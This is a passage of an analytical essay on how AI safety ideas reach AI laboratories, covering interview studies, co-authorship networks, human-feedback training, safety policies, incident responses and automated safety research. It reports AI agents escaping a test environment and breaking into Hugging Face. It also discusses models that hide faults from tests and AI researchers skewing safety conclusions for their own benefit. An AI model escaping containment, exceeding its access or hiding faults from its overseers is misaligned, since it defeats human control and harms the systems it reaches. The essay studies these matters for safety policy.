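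Laboratory staff have seen unpublished results and watched earlier objections fail, which may be good reasons to take the possibility seriously. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory, and companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through papers on self-improving AI or personal contacts, so the 25 they interviewed had probably thought about the subject more than most.

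If the pattern holds more widely, an argument about this risk doesn't need years to reach the people who build AI, because it is already common in their offices. But people accept that something is dangerous long before they change what they do about it, and Anthropic and its rivals are still automating more of their research every year.

### Who works with whom

Safety researchers are also divided from people who study AI's present harms. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers on safety or ethics. Among those who worked only on safety or only on ethics, 83.1 percent of collaborations were with someone in the same field. If they had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent.

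The links between the two sides depend on a few papers and people. Five percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections, and removing the 200 best-connected authors, about 4 percent of the total, raises the 83 percent figure to 90 percent. But the division is less complete than these numbers suggest, because 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers had published on both subjects or combined them. The study doesn't measure how often safety researchers work with people who make AI more capable, which would matter more for whether a method gets used.

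Prominent authors have an advantage in spreading safety research, as prestigious universities do in spreading other ideas. Chu and colleagues studied 31 benchmarks that test language models for hallucination or for weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. They ranked the benchmarks by citations per day and by the h-index of the most prominent author. Someone with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71.

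Two researchers tried to run each benchmark, allowing up to four hours for repairs. Only 39 percent ran without changes. These were cited significantly more often than benchmarks with no code available, but benchmarks that needed repairs were not cited significantly more often than those without code. Code quality had no clear relation to citations or to the authors' prominence.

These are only correlations, and citing a benchmark is different from using it. Famous researchers may attract attention because of their names, or they may choose more useful things to measure. Still, an unknown researcher can't do much about name recognition but can easily do something about the code.

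### Three ideas that reached the laboratories

The stages are easier to see in ideas that companies have taken up. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers were enough. The method lets people train a system towards a goal they can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. Some of its inventors hoped it would make advanced AI safer.

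In January 2022, OpenAI first made language models trained on human feedback the default for its customers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT followed in November, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were also using human feedback. The method took four and a half years to reach a major product and about two more to come into general use. It worked best on large language models that did not yet exist in 2017, so much of the delay had little to do with persuading developers to use it.

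Frontier safety policies spread faster. In these policies, companies say which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Meta and xAI did so in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft.

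Following a safety policy can be harder than publishing one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By then the practice of publishing safety policies had spread to every leading American laboratory, but the company that started it had weakened its most demanding promise. California has passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, so part of the practice now depends less on goodwill.

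The newest of the three ideas is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

By the end of the month, OpenAI and five other companies had also signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their AI from hacking other systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. He and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the donation was personal.

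| Stage | Human feedback | Safety policies | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | June 2017 | September 2023 | September 2026 |
| First leading company uses it or commits to it | January 2022 | September 2023 | September 2026 |
| Most leading American companies | End of 2023 | February 2025 | Two have pledged |
| Routine practice | Yes | Publication, yes; costly promises, partly | Not yet shown |

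A company has put a pledge about evaluators into practice when outsiders can test its unreleased models and report what they find without its approval. An agreement to work with auditors doesn't establish either. Altman's quick response therefore shows that a company can make a promise quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast the company can change its work.

### Few people to persuade, few to say no

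These cases support the idea that when talent and power are concentrated, only a few people need to accept a safety idea. A handful of executives could commit several companies to publishing policies without first persuading the thousands of researchers who attend AI conferences. Field's survey of mostly academic experts may therefore be a poor guide to how soon laboratories will act.

The same concentration lets a few people block an idea, and outsiders may never learn that anyone suggested it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and 17 expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research abilities for themselves or governments. If that happens, outsiders could propose safeguards for such systems but not test them.

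A safety idea's chance of success depends on how many companies have to adopt it. Suppose each of five laboratories has an 80 percent chance of adopting an idea. If their decisions are independent, at least one will almost certainly adopt it, but there is only a 33 percent chance that all five will. An idea that works when one laboratory uses it, such as a better test for hidden faults, therefore has good prospects, while one that needs every laboratory, such as a shared limit on training, could fail because of one refusal. In practice the decisions aren't independent. Altman's pledge followed Amodei's, and a company may be more willing to accept a burdensome rule once its rivals have.

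Funding is concentrated too. One organisation gave nearly three-quarters of the philanthropic money in the bulletin's list for 2025, and only about 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. A safety idea they overlook or dislike may be hard to fund elsewhere.

Dependence on a few donors could also discourage criticism. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that safety researchers avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing money or job opportunities. The center is a party to the dispute, as it organised a public statement against the company. The center also describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the sole funder of the field, which doesn't fit the bulletin's list, because Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But the founders' pledge could make the claim about dependence more accurate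 in future. More than 1,000 people signed the statement, so people can criticise the company, though perhaps mainly those who don't rely on its money.

### What laboratories will pay for

More money for research produces more safety ideas, but laboratories still have to want to use them. OpenAI's 2022 training with human feedback took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, and it made a better product that customers liked. Pausing would have been expensive and helped competitors, and Anthropic's promise to do it lasted less than three years.

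The cost of a safety method can be expressed as a delay. If a laboratory's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a method takes up a share s of it, the laboratory falls behind by:

delay = −ln(1 − s) / ln(15) years

A safety method that uses 2 percent of effective compute delays the laboratory by about three days, and one that uses 10 percent delays it by about two weeks. At 30 percent the delay is about seven weeks, as long as a typical model has held the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A laboratory can therefore adopt many small safety measures without noticing the delay, but it could lose the lead by adopting a single large one. The formula includes only compute, so any time spent holding back a finished model for testing adds to the delay.

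This supports a modest version of the claim that funding speeds up adoption only when a method is cheap or commercially useful. The literal claim is too strong, because funding can also speed up adoption by training people. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers whose first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies. The money put people who knew safety methods inside companies that could use them, even though it did not make any of those methods cheaper. That took years, and some of the fellows might have joined those companies without the programme.

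Laws can also make a company adopt a safety measure it would not pay for voluntarily. Funding may then matter because someone has to work out in advance what the law should require.

### What incidents can do

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By the end of August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, had published reports on the incident. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Amodei's proposal came within days, and the agreement with Trump followed before the end of the month.

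Public attention rose just as quickly. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that the importance voters gave to AI increased as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's polling. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had struggled to get lawmakers' attention, arranged a meeting with one member of Congress, and about six came.

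The government also began to act in October, when a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting, ordered a report on AI risks and asked an official to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

An incident can bring attention and promises within weeks, which Field's articles could not do, though they take only a few minutes to read. But the order of events doesn't prove that the break-in caused everything that followed. Coxon's resignation was a separate event, and Amodei might have made his proposal anyway.

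The quick response also relied on slow earlier work. Redwood Research could investigate because it already had experts and a $36 million grant. Congressman Greg Casar had read a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of extinction, and thezvi credits the book with preparing him to react. Without such preparation, officials might have been just as alarmed but with fewer proposals to choose from.

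Incidents also help some safety ideas more than others. A break-in by AI agents is a strong argument for better containment, outside investigators and incident reports, but a much weaker one for research on problems that haven't yet caused visible harm. Relying on incidents alone for lessons is unsafe, because the first serious one might be too large to recover from.

### Keeping up with capability

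Whether any of these speeds is fast enough depends on how much AI changes while an idea spreads. The table shows how many points the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise during each delay, at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Interval | Time | Growth in capability at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in to the agreement with Trump | 11 weeks | 3 points |
| First safety policy to publication by five leading American companies | 17 months | 20 points |
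| First paper on human feedback to its use in a major language product | 4½ years | 64 points |

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 19-fold in 17 months. Companies that take that long to agree on a safeguard may therefore apply it to systems very different from the ones it was designed for.

A slow start matters less if a safety idea keeps working as models improve, with little adjustment for each new one. Training on human feedback took years to come into use, but then worked for several generations of models. A test for one dangerous ability can become useless much sooner, because a capable enough model passes every version of it.

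### AI systems that do safety research

If AI could do alignment research (work on making AI pursue its users' or developers' intended goals), the field would no longer be limited to several hundred people. AI agents could try far more ideas and write code that laboratories could use immediately, which would shorten some stages of adoption. The method in the earlier example takes 24 months to adopt. If agents helped laboratories learn it and make it routine ten times as fast, adoption would take about nine months, six of them spent on persuasion.

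More ideas would also take more work to judge. If agents produced 1,000 proposals and only 20 were worth adopting, a reviewer who judged both good and bad proposals correctly 80 percent of the time would approve 16 good ones and 196 bad ones. Fewer than one in twelve approved proposals would be worth adopting, so someone would have to test all 212 or review them again.

Agents might also do the reviewing, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. The best model in Baig and colleagues' test matched the human experts' choices only 60 percent of the time. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also thought that AI would find it harder to tell good ideas from bad ones than to produce them. Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt, as it can for some safety problems, such as finding inputs that make a model break its rules. Other problems have no reliable score,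 because a model that hides its faults may give the same test answers as a model without any.

Automated safety research has a further difficulty that other automated research doesn't share. If the AI doing the research is unreliable or has goals its developers did not intend, its conclusions about safety may be wrong in ways that benefit it or that nobody notices. People would have to check the work, at least until they had good reason to trust the AI.

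Managers would still have to make the hardest decisions even if automated research were excellent. An agent can show that a safeguard works and write the code for it, but if the safeguard takes 30 percent of a laboratory's effective compute or delays a product, someone at the company still has to agree to use it. Rival laboratories would have to agree too, and they could copy the safeguard only if its owner published it.
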